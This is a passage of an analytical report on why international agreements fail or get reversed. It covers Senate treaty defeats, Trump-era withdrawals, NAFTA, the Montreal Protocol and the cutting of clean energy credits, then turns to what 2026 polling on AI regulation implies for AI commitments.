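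Politicians may also have good reasons to distrust the polls. In September 2002, Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans favoured invading Iraq if the United Nations supported it, and 37 per cent if the United Nations opposed it. President George W. Bush wanted Congress to let him act without UN approval. A Democratic strategist told The Washington Post that every House Democrat in a tight race planned to vote to let him do so. Zaller thinks these Democrats expected that if they voted no, Republicans would call them weak and voters would turn on them, whatever the polls showed at the time. He uses the term "latent opinion" for what voters will think by the next election, after the other party has attacked.

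Elites who misjudge current public opinion could still correctly predict what voters will think at the next election. A senator who relied on the broad support for arms control in 1979 to defend a vote for SALT II would have been mistaken. Kertzer and colleagues asked elites to estimate current opinion, so their surveys don't measure how well elites predict voters' views after a political fight over an agreement.

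### Whether low support is a symptom or a cause

If voters take their opinions from politicians, low support for an agreement may be a sign of a coming reversal rather than its cause. Republican opinion on trade became less favorable after Trump began his campaign, which fits this account fairly well.

Leaders cannot always persuade voters. Politicians avoid positions that they expect voters to reject, so researchers who study real events mostly see the cues that were likely to work. Zaller now thinks that such studies, including his own, overstate the power of leaders for this reason. The Greek government defended the Prespa agreement and the South Korean government defended the "comfort women" agreement, but most people in each country still opposed their government's agreement.

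De Vries and colleagues give voters a larger role. They point out that people in Brazil, Britain, the Philippines and the United States have elected politicians who promised to leave international institutions. But people may vote for such a candidate for other reasons. Zaller cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that people who adopted their party's position during an election campaign did not then base their vote on it. Opinions that voters adopt from a leader may put little pressure on that leader to leave an agreement or to stay in it.

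Better evidence on timing would help to show whether politicians' attacks on an agreement reduce public support or respond to its decline. Researchers could interview the same people repeatedly, starting before any prominent politician had attacked the agreement, and keep a dated record of what politicians said. If support fell before the attacks, politicians may have been following voters. The Paris study followed the same people over time, but it began nearly eight years after Trump first announced that the United States would leave.

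It would also help to know which voters changed their minds. If they are following a leader's cues, support for the agreement should fall most among that leader's own supporters who follow the news closely. If they are reacting to the agreement itself, support should fall among the people it harms, whichever party they prefer. For a trade agreement, these would be workers in industries that compete with imports.

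Public opinion may be almost the same in a country where an opponent of an agreement narrowly wins office and one where an opponent narrowly loses. If governments leave the agreement mainly where the opponent won, the leader matters more than the level of public support.

None of these comparisons would show whether a leader was acting on a false belief about voters. To test this, researchers could give accurate polls to randomly chosen legislators and see whether they defend an agreement more often than their colleagues. If they did, mistaken beliefs about the public would be helping to end agreements, even where the public wanted to keep them.

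## Organised opposition and public indifference compared

Politicians strongly influence what voters think of an agreement, but this does not explain why some attacks on agreements succeed. One explanation is that a small group badly wants to end the agreement, while a much larger group mildly favours it and does nothing. The other is that hardly anyone cares either way, so a leader who dislikes the agreement can withdraw without losing support.

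If organised opposition is decisive, opponents would defeat agreements wherever they have the power to block them, even when polls show public support. If public indifference is enough, leaders would reverse any agreement they dislike, whether or not anyone lobbies them to do so.

### Why a few opponents can outweigh many supporters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to act on an interest they share. Everyone benefits from success whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. This temptation is stronger when the interest is diffuse, with many people each having a little at stake, than when it is concentrated in a few people who each have a lot at stake.

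Suppose an agreement is worth $10 to each of a million people and costs each of a thousand others $5,000. The gains come to $10 million and the losses to $5 million, so the country is better off with the agreement. Writing to a senator takes an hour, which everyone values at $20. A supporter who thinks only of the money won't write, since even a letter certain to save the agreement would take $20 worth of time and bring in $10. An opponent should write if the letter raises the chance of ending the agreement by more than 0.4 percentage points (20 ÷ 5,000). If half the opponents write, and one supporter in ten thousand writes out of public spirit, the senator gets 500 letters against the agreement and 100 in favour.

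Even opponents have little reason to write, because one letter among 500 is unlikely to change the odds by 0.4 points. Olson argued that large groups mostly organise when members get something outsiders do not, and that lobbying is a by-product. The Home School Legal Defense Association, an American group for parents who teach their children at home, fits this well. ProPublica's *Small group goes great lengths to block homeschooling regulation* reports that the $120 annual fee entitles a family to legal help if social workers visit. The association's members teach only about 15 per cent of home-schooled children, but its email alerts have produced enough calls to jam a legislator's phone lines.

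Olson was mainly explaining groups with money at stake. His theory works less well for the people who defeated the two treaties below, who acted mostly from conviction.

### The nuclear test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later, where the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, refused to hold hearings. The treaty needed 67 votes in favour, and on 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

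Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, cites a June 1999 poll in which 82 per cent of Americans, and 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Kimball directed the coalition that released the poll and was campaigning for the treaty. Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* reports a survey from the week after the vote, in which 47 per cent called the rejection a bad thing and 26 per cent a good thing. Half had not heard about it. Republicans were evenly divided, with 37 per cent on each side. The two polls used different questions, but some Republicans had probably adopted their senators' view by the time of the second.

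The opposition began with two Republican senators, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia. The Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country* describes how they quietly canvassed their colleagues from May 1999. By June they had found about 30 opponents, and by mid-September they had 34, enough to block the treaty. Helms and the majority leader, Trent Lott, wanted at least 40 before risking a vote, because Republicans had given way to White House pressure over a chemical weapons treaty in 1997. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, helped persuade the waverers, and by the end of September 44 senators had promised to vote no.

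Democrats had spent the summer demanding a vote, apparently without knowing about this count. When Lott suddenly offered one on 29 September, they negotiated a little more time and accepted. In September, supporters thought they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators. But with 34 senators firmly against, the treaty could have got at most 66 votes, one too few.

Once Democrats realised they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. Changing the schedule required every senator's consent, and a handful of Republicans, including Kyl and Helms, refused. They objected partly because signing alone creates some legal duties, as it did with SALT II, so a delay would have kept the United States from testing. But these few could not have forced the vote by themselves. Returning to the treaty required a simple majority, and Democrats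 tried to block that step but lost 55 to 45 on party lines.

Clinton appointed a coordinator to win approval for NATO's expansion in 1998 but never appointed one for the test ban, although arms control groups repeatedly asked him to. Kimball's *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that the administration did almost nothing to win over the Republicans most interested in international cooperation. The most important of them, Richard Lugar, announced his opposition six days before the vote.

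In the test ban case, unlike the letter-writing example, most of the visible public pressure was on the losing side. According to Kimball, campaigners generated a massive number of calls to the Senate in favour of the treaty, and fewer than ten of more than 100 newspaper editorials favoured rejection. The determined minority that opposed the treaty was a small group within the Senate.

Even so, its members gave some thought to voters. The Washington Examiner reports that all but one of the 17 Republican senators seeking re-election in 2000 were happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, early enough that it would not hurt their campaigns. They seem to have been right that voters would lose interest. Vice-President Al Gore began running advertisements about the treaty the day after the vote, but it played little part in the presidential election he lost a year later.

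### The disability convention, 2012

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities bans discrimination against disabled people and drew heavily on American law. President Obama signed it in July 2009 and sent it to the Senate in May 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* records that a Senate committee backed it by 13 votes to 6 that July. On 4 December the full Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the two thirds required.

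The available polling is weak. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Recent Poll* (2014) reports that 65 per cent favoured ratification and 23 per cent opposed it, and that even Republicans favoured it by 51 to 32. But the pollsters asked only likely voters in twelve closely contested states, almost two years after the Senate vote. They also told respondents that the treaty would not change American law or cost anything, which was the supporters' main argument.

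The UN disabilities convention had organised supporters as well as organised opponents. According to the National Catholic Register's *Parents’ Rights Groups Lead Successful Fight to Stop U.N. Disabilities Treaty*, about 300 disability, veterans' and civil rights groups supported it and about 40 groups opposed it. The opponents included a home-schooling association, anti-abortion groups and an organisation led by Rick Santorum, a former Republican presidential candidate. Many home-schoolers feared that a clause on "the best interests of the child" would let officials overrule parents. The convention's committee can only make recommendations, which have no force in American law.

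Worried parents called senators of both parties. Welna (2012) reports that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, got dozens of calls and letters telling him to vote no, but he and every other Democrat who voted supported the convention. The pressure was more effective on Republicans. Washington Monthly's *The power of the homeschool lobby* (2012) attributes this to home-schoolers' influence in the party's presidential contests, especially the Iowa caucuses, where a few committed activists can make a large difference.

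Most of the "no" votes were probably in place before the final campaign. In September, 36 Republican senators signed a letter opposing consideration of any treaty between the November election and the new Congress. The campaign seems to have mainly affected a few senators whom supporters were counting on. On 27 November, according to the Congressional Record (2012), a senator speaking for the convention still listed Jerry Moran of Kansas as a supporter. Bangor Daily News' *Senatorial profiles in cowardice* (2012) relays a report that Moran and Pat Roberts, also of Kansas, had personally promised their votes to Bob Dole, the disabled veteran who had once led the Senate's Republicans. Both voted no while Dole was in the chamber in his wheelchair.

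Supporters also complained that Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas and Roy Blunt of Missouri had deserted them without warning. Even with all four senators' votes, the convention would have had 65, one fewer than it needed.

Supporters had relied on private promises and brought the convention to a vote in the session that 36 senators had ruled out. IPS's *U.N. Disabilities Treaty Rejected by U.S. Senate* (2012) reports that some activists also blamed the White House for weak lobbying. An opponent, Austin Ruse, told WORLD's *Voted down* that supporters never showed how the treaty would help Americans. He had a point, because supporters were promising that the treaty would change nothing at home, and its benefits for disabled Americans travelling abroad were uncertain.

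Further organising by supporters did not get the convention ratified. Common Dreams (2013) reported that more than 600 American disability organisations backed it by the following July. The committee approved it again in 2014, but the full Senate did not take it up.

Both treaties support the idea that a determined minority can defeat something most people favour, but the minority needed a favourable voting rule or a disciplined party. The disability convention would have passed if it had needed only a simple majority, but the test ban would still have failed.

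### The reversals side by side

The table compares these two treaties with the other main reversals.

| | SALT II | Test ban | Disability convention | Trans-Pacific Partnership | Iran deal | Paris Agreement | South Korea–Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support | 25% for, 26% against | 82% for | 65% for | 70% had heard nothing | 32% for, 40% against | 59% against leaving, 28% for | 43% for, 51% against |
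| Salience | Low | Low | Probably low | Low | Low by 2018 | Low | High |
| Organised opponents | Defence hawks | Group of senators | Home-schoolers, conservative groups | Unions, environmental groups | Pro-Israel lobby | Think tanks, senators | Survivors' groups |
| Organised defenders | Few and lukewarm | Arms control groups, scientists | About 300 groups | Business and farm lobbies | Arms control groups, J Street | Large companies, mildly | Hardly any |
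| Who could end it | One third of the Senate | One third of the Senate | One third of the Senate | Either house of Congress, or the president | President | President | President |
| Result | Never ratified, limits mostly kept | Rejected 48–51 | Fell short, 61–38 | US withdrew, others went ahead | US left in 2018 | US left in 2020 and 2026 | Foundation closed, deal formally in place |

The poll questions differed widely, so the support figures are only roughly comparable. They range from slightly negative to overwhelmingly positive, yet the agreements still fell. Salience varied less, and was low or probably low in every American case.

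However, public indifference cannot have caused the reversals by itself, because it is just as typical of agreements that last, such as the one behind the Universal Postal Union. Indifference seems to make leaving an agreement easier without giving anyone a reason to leave.

The three Senate defeats resulted from organised opposition, whereas the withdrawals from the Iran and Paris agreements resulted mainly from the president's own preference. The Iran deal survived Congress in 2015 although most senators opposed it, but President Trump, who disliked it, withdrew in 2018 without a vote. Congress had already set aside the Trans-Pacific Partnership when Trump withdrew from it.

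A leader may not need pressure from organised opponents to withdraw from an international agreement. Trump included the International Lead and Zinc Study Group in his withdrawals of January 2026, though a lobby against it seems unlikely.

This argument risks being circular. Somebody has to decide to reverse an agreement, so anyone who looks for a push to reverse it will find one. The argument is informative only because strong pushes sometimes fail, as the campaign against the Panama Canal treaties did. Public indifference is also not always necessary for a reversal. South Koreans cared a great deal about the agreement with Japan, and their anger was part of the push to reverse it.

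### Whether a change of government explains more

A simpler reading of the table is that agreements fall when a new government takes over. This fits the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement and the South Korean case, the only agreements in the table already in operation when a government turned against them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding about diverging preferences also offers some support, since an election can move a government's preferences away from those of an organisation's other members.

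A change of government does not explain the Senate defeats. Carter, Clinton and Obama each failed to get through the Senate a treaty they had signed themselves, and Obama had won re-election a month before the vote on the disability treaty. Several European countries also abandoned the migration compact without a change of government. Conversely, Reagan kept the Panama Canal treaties and Mitsotakis kept the Prespa Agreement, although both had campaigned against them.

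A change of government is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reversal. But it seems to predict reversal better than any poll when one leader can end an agreement alone and there is still something to undo. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of organised opposition, because opponents influence what candidates promise. Republican candidates were already promising to abandon the Iran deal in 2015, when lobbying against it was at its height.

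Seven cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributes, and they are not all independent, since Trump made the decision to leave in three of them. Three yes-or-no factors (high salience, organised opponents and a hostile leader in office) give eight possible combinations, but only three appear in the table. Every agreement in the table had organised opponents, so it can't show how often agreements are reversed without them.

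The test ban shows that broad public support does not always protect a treaty, and any one of the Senate defeats shows that a reversal does not require a change of government. They cannot show whether a change of government explains most reversals, because people remember these cases for having failed.

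## Whether agreements can create their own defenders

Few American companies stood to lose much when the United States left the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement. Negotiators might make an agreement last by giving someone a strong reason to defend it. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that political conflict also creates defenders, so a treaty that passes too easily is likely to be fragile.

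### Treaties that nobody had to fight for

Nzelibe, a law professor at Northwestern University, distinguishes consensus treaties, which pass with little opposition, from conflict treaties, which pass after a hard political fight. A unanimous vote may only mean that no group cared enough to object, in which case perhaps none will care enough to defend the treaty later. A fight discourages half-hearted supporters and gives the rest practice working together. It also shows foreign governments that the treaty's supporters can beat its opponents.

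According to Nzelibe, consensus treaties tend to have three weaknesses:

- **Illusory reciprocity.** In an investment treaty, two governments promise not to seize property belonging to each other's investors without compensation. The US Constitution already forbids such seizures, so the promise mainly constrains the other country. If Bolivia left its treaty and took American property, the United States could not respond by taking Bolivian property. A country that breaks a trade treaty, by contrast, can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs.
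- **Diffuse benefits.** Every foreign investor gains a little from the right to sue a government before an international panel. Few companies ever use it, and a company that wants protection can negotiate its own contract instead, so none has much reason to lobby for the treaty.
- **Unpredictable costs.** Nobody knows at the start whether a future lawsuit will hurt sugar growers, environmentalists or doctors, so none of them opposes the treaty. Once a case threatens one group, that group has a strong reason to attack it.

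The theory covers only treaties likely to impose unexpected burdens, so it allows that an undemanding agreement such as the postal union can last without anyone having fought for it.

### Investment and the Criminal Court against trade

The first US investment treaties passed the Senate unanimously, and unions and large multinationals took little interest in them. Once governments began losing cases under investment treaties, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left the World Bank's convention on investment disputes, South Africa and Indonesia ended some of their treaties, and India rewrote its standard treaty after losing one case.

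The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, also began with little public attention. Kenyan legislators seem not to have considered that it might prosecute Kenyans. In 2013 Kenya elected a president and a deputy president who both faced charges there, and in 2017 the African Union backed a mass withdrawal.

Trade agreements met more opposition at first. American unions fought NAFTA with their largest lobbying campaign since the 1930s, and in 1993 it passed the House by only 234 votes to 200. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, later ruled against US tax breaks for exporters, and Congress twice repealed the offending law. In 2000, some members of Congress proposed leaving the WTO, but the House rejected the proposal by 363 votes to 56.

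The best test may be within NAFTA. Legislators debated its trade rules for months but ignored the chapter that let investors sue governments. Senator John Kerry said in 2002 that "there wasn't one word of debate" about it. Nzelibe suggests that resentment of the resulting lawsuits later weakened the Trans-Pacific Partnership. When a new agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020, the three governments kept most of the tariff-free trade but ended investor lawsuits between the United States and Canada and restricted those involving Mexico. The investor chapter, which nobody had fought over, fared worse than the trade rules, as the theory predicts. However, this may also be because governments could drop it without disrupting factories.

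That difference is a problem for the theory generally. Trade treaties faced a harder fight, but they also offer larger and more regular benefits, and partners can retaliate if a country breaks them. Nzelibe's comparison can't separate the effect of the fight from that of the benefits.

### What has happened since 2018

The International Criminal Court did not suffer a mass withdrawal, although Nzelibe thought it might be facing an existential crisis. South Africa and Gambia cancelled their exits, and by early 2026 only Burundi and the Philippines had left. Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali then gave formal notice in June 2026, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Parliamentarians urge Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali to stay in the International*. They will leave in June 2027. Al-Haq's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* (2026) reports that Venezuela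 and Chad had also announced withdrawals by late August.

The recent exits fit the theory fairly well. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal from ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) accuses the three Sahel governments' forces of mass killings of civilians, so their leaders have reason to fear prosecution. The court has organised defenders, and more than 133 groups joined an appeal to protect it, but they have little power over military governments. Even so, the court had 125 member countries in 2025, and most of its African members have stayed. WTOP's *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that Hungary cancelled its withdrawal after Viktor Orbán lost power. American pressure on the court may also help explain why several countries decided to leave at about the same time.

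The WTO's recent history is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its appeals body had seven judges and needed three for each case. Every member country had to agree to each appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment, which Nzelibe mentions as an example of governments expressing displeasure without leaving the system. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one judge remained. President Biden kept the block. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

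Exporters, who were supposed to defend the system, did not stop the United States from blocking the appointment of judges to its appeals body. Their gains came from low tariffs, and few could have said how much losing the appeals body would cost them. American steelmakers and other industries that relied on duties against cheap imports had a clearer interest in weakening it. The United States could also block judges without a vote in Congress.

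In April 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on most countries, breaking limits the United States had accepted in the WTO. China retaliated, and the two countries agreed to cut their tariffs sharply after each side's had passed 100 per cent. But the European Union, Japan and many others accepted higher American tariffs without raising their own, so the threat of retaliation was much weaker than Nzelibe assumed. A government can also sometimes pay an agreement's defenders instead of keeping the agreement. When American farmers lost sales to China, the administration offered them $12 billion in aid.

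In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of these tariffs did not authorise them. Small importers and several states had brought the cases under American law rather than WTO rules. Trump then imposed new tariffs under other laws. Nzelibe was right that powerful countries would not rush to leave the WTO, but the United States, its most powerful member, has stayed while ignoring some of its main rules.

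### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The American company DuPont was the largest producer and had resisted regulation for years.

Substitutes for CFCs were possible but more expensive, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had cut back its research on them in the early 1980s for this reason. A ban would create a market for substitutes, and a worldwide ban would also stop foreign competitors from selling cheaper CFCs. In 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobby endorsed international limits.

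The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. It was a consensus treaty by Nzelibe's definition, but it has lasted, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The vote did follow some conflict, since companies had fought over regulation for a decade. But the companies that later defended the protocol did so mainly because they were selling substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, not because they had won a fight for it.

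DuPont changed its position because of scientific evidence as well as profit. In early March 1988 the company still refused to promise to stop producing CFCs. It made that promise later that month, just after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over much of the world. The protocol probably began largely because of the science, while the market for substitutes made it easier to keep and extend.

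Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, were already selling replacements. In December 2020 Trump signed a spending law that included similar cuts in the United States.

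By then American manufacturers had to change their products anyway. Joining the Kigali Amendment would protect their access to foreign markets, because members are due to stop trading HFCs with non-members in 2033. The US Chamber of Commerce and the air-conditioning industry campaigned for it. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. A climate treaty had won a two-thirds majority in a Senate that would almost certainly have rejected the Paris Agreement. Trump's withdrawals of January 2026 included the climate convention but not the Montreal Protocol.

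### North American free trade

In April 2017, Trump's staff drafted an order to take the United States out of NAFTA. The agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, showed Trump a map of the places that would lose most from withdrawal, many of which had voted for him. Trump also spoke to the leaders of Canada and Mexico, then announced that he would renegotiate instead. He later told The Washington Post that the map showed how many farmers supported him.

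American farmers sold large amounts of maize, meat and other food to Mexico, which could have raised tariffs quickly if NAFTA ended. Carmakers had spent more than twenty years building supply chains in which parts crossed the borders several times. In October 2017 manufacturers, suppliers and dealers formed a joint campaign to keep the agreement. Trump may have been threatening to leave only to get a better deal, so it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered, but he listened to the farm argument when he had the withdrawal order ready.

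NAFTA's replacement, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), passed the House by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10, and took effect on 1 July 2020. By these votes it was a consensus treaty, but it also inherited NAFTA's defenders. In March 2025 Trump put 25 per cent tariffs on most goods from Canada and Mexico. A day later, after talking to three carmakers, he exempted cars that met the agreement's rules, and soon afterwards he exempted all other goods that met them.

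The USMCA includes a review every six years, at which the three countries can extend it for another sixteen years. On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico agreed to extend it and the United States declined, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed*. The countries must now review it every year. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement stays in force until 1 July 2036 and that the three leaders can still extend it at any time.

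US trade with Canada and Mexico was worth $1.9 trillion a year by the time negotiations to renew their trade agreement began. Wiseman (2026), in *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations to renew North American*, reports that many businesses wanted stability, while Trump was threatening to pull out. American negotiators were also making demands that could move some car production to the United States. These demands would disrupt carmakers' supply chains but might please American car workers, so the industry's support for the agreement does not mean that its workers support it too.

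Staying in the agreement has not kept trade free. About $20 billion a year of Canadian goods face a 50 per cent American tariff (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*). After meeting Trump on 18 November, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). The agreement's defenders have so far prevented an exit but not secured an extension.

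### The clean energy credits that Congress cut

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to companies and households that invested in clean energy. It was a domestic law, not an international agreement, but its designers also meant it to create its own defenders. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (2024) sets out the theory that subsidies build up new industries, which then defend the policy. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) calls the law a "most likely case" for winning votes, because it promised early benefits and few direct costs.

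Money from Biden's climate law went largely to places Republicans represented. Olorunnipa reports in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* that Republicans held 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from a credit for advanced manufacturing. About three quarters of all the clean energy manufacturing investment announced since the law passed was also in Republican districts.

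Many people expected this to protect the credits. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. Two months later, according to Grist, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking for any changes to be limited. In May the House nevertheless voted 215 to 214 for a tax bill that ended most of the credits early. The bill would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

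The Senate passed a milder version by 51 votes to 50, and the House accepted it in July by 218 to 214. According to pv magazine, Brian Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie were the only House Republicans who voted against the final bill. All 17 Republicans from the districts with the most to gain voted for it.

One explanation is that many of the benefits had not arrived. According to The Daily Climate's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo*, companies had spent only $321 billion of the $843 billion in investment they had announced. People who might have been hired with the rest had no jobs yet to defend. By contrast, when Republicans tried to repeal President Obama's health care law in 2017, millions of people already had insurance under it, and the attempt failed.

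Voters also did not connect the factories with the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley's *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (2026) found that people living near new projects were more likely to notice them but no more likely to credit the Biden administration. They mostly credited their governors, who claimed credit more often than the White House did. Wadley's *Voters credit governors, not Biden White House, for clean energy projects* reports that two thirds of Americans thought green projects were good for the economy, but this opinion did not lead them to support the policy behind the projects.

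Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd studied battery plants in Hardin County, Kentucky, and Marshall, Michigan, for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*. The Hardin County plant was expected to create 5,000 jobs, or one for every 22 residents. Yet local leaders in both places mostly credited their states, and many thought the money was safe whatever Congress did. Future workers often lived elsewhere, while opponents already lived nearby. In Marshall, three challengers who campaigned against the plant won seats on the township board in August 2024. Nationally, the researchers found no sign that counties with new plants gave Democrats more support in that year's presidential election.

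Public ignorance explains why voters did not punish their representatives, but the companies knew what they would lose. They seem to have failed to save the credits more because of party loyalty and the design of the bill. The energy cuts were part of a much larger package of tax cuts and other Republican priorities, and Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* describes them as an afterthought in the House debate. A Republican who wanted to save the credits had to vote against the whole package. Trump had also personally attacked the credits. After Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticised the bill, Trump attacked him repeatedly, and Tillis announced that he would not seek re-election.

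The beneficiaries were strong enough to change some details but not to stop the cuts. Senators removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects, and nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept their credits for several more years.

### Which benefits produce useful defenders

Agreements seem more likely to create their own defenders when the benefits arrive early, go mainly to a small number of groups, are easy to trace to the agreement, and would disappear if the country left. The table applies these four conditions to the five main cases. Some of the ratings are matters of judgement, and five cases are too few to test four conditions well.

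| | Early | Concentrated | Visible | Lost on exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Within a few years | Yes | To companies | Largely | Kept and extended |
| NAFTA in 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replaced by a similar agreement |
| WTO appeals body | Yes | No | No | Hard to tell | Stopped working in 2019 |
| Investment treaties | Only in a dispute | No | Rarely | Often only years later | Many ended or rewritten |
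| Clean energy credits | Often not | Yes | To companies, not voters | Yes | Mostly cut |

Investors often lose little at first when a country leaves an investment treaty, so they have less reason to fight the exit. The Netherlands' treaty with Venezuela, for example, protected existing investments for fifteen years after it ended. Nzelibe notes that this arrangement is common.

These conditions do not guarantee that an agreement survives, because its beneficiaries must also have influence over whoever decides. Trump needed farmers' votes in 2017 and kept NAFTA. In 2025 he could offer them money instead, and House Republicans feared him more than they feared the battery makers. Irreversible steps, such as the transfer of the Panama Canal, still hold when their beneficiaries lose influence.

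### When the defenders protect a bad agreement

A group that profits from an agreement will defend it whether or not it is good for everyone else. Nzelibe accepts this, but says the argument is about how long treaties last, not whether they make people better off. For decades, for example, textile makers in rich countries kept special protection from foreign competition, which raised the price of clothes and reduced poorer countries' exports. Trade negotiators then agreed to phase it out over the ten years to January 2005.

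Even the Montreal Protocol gave some of its defenders a reason to resist improving it. It created a large market for HFCs for chemical companies, and governments took until 2016 to agree on worldwide cuts. The companies accepted those cuts more readily because some of them had newer chemicals to sell. Without these newer chemicals, the companies might have gone from being the protocol's most useful defenders to being the main obstacle to improving it.

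Nzelibe's preferred safeguard is the escape clause, which lets a government suspend part of an agreement when it hurts a powerful group. World trade rules, for instance, allow temporary protection against a sudden rise in imports that causes serious injury. Such clauses work best when the dispute is about money, which the two sides can divide. They are harder to write for human rights treaties, where one side may see any compromise as a defeat. International judges may also interpret escape clauses so narrowly that they give no real relief.

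Another safeguard is a fixed date for reviewing the agreement, as in the USMCA. A review lets governments correct mistakes without leaving, but it also gives a hostile president a regular opportunity to demand concessions. A car company deciding where to build a factory may need to know what tariffs it will face for the next twenty years. If yearly reviews lead it to build elsewhere or wait, the agreement will have fewer defenders at the next review.

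## What the evidence implies for AI commitments

Farmers and carmakers had a great deal to lose when President Trump considered leaving NAFTA in 2017, but hardly anyone would suffer an obvious loss if a government or company dropped a promise it made at an AI summit. However, much of the public already has a view on AI, which may give AI commitments an advantage over SALT II or the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

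### What voters want and how much they care

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September, 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. Three other autumn polls found that majorities in both parties held similar views: AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a University of Southern California (USC) survey that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) describe in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*.

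| Autumn 2026, per cent who agree | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too quickly | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Navigator: want more regulation of AI | 66 | 74 | 61 |
| USC: government does too little to regulate AI | 76 | 86 | 68 |

None of these questions mentions China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents still split over slowing down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. A politician who wanted to attack an AI agreement would probably start by warning that it would let China get ahead.

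Poll results also depend on the options offered. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports two-thirds support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. When Quinnipiac offered several options a few weeks later, only 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose slowing down.

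Pollsters have asked much less about international agreements on AI. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 21 per cent chose an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, and the same share chose AI companies.

AI is rising as a political priority but remains well behind the cost of living. In Navigator's polls, the share of respondents who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026, when 61 per cent chose inflation. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites another AP-NORC poll from October, in which 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85 per cent named the economy. People can care about AI without having heard of any summit promise, so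 these figures overstate the attention a broken promise would get.

Concern about AI varies widely outside the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in early 2025 and found that about half of adults in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about one in six in South Korea. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. In a British survey published that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. Both surveys predate the rise in American attention to AI, and opinion elsewhere may have moved as well.

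### Who has organised

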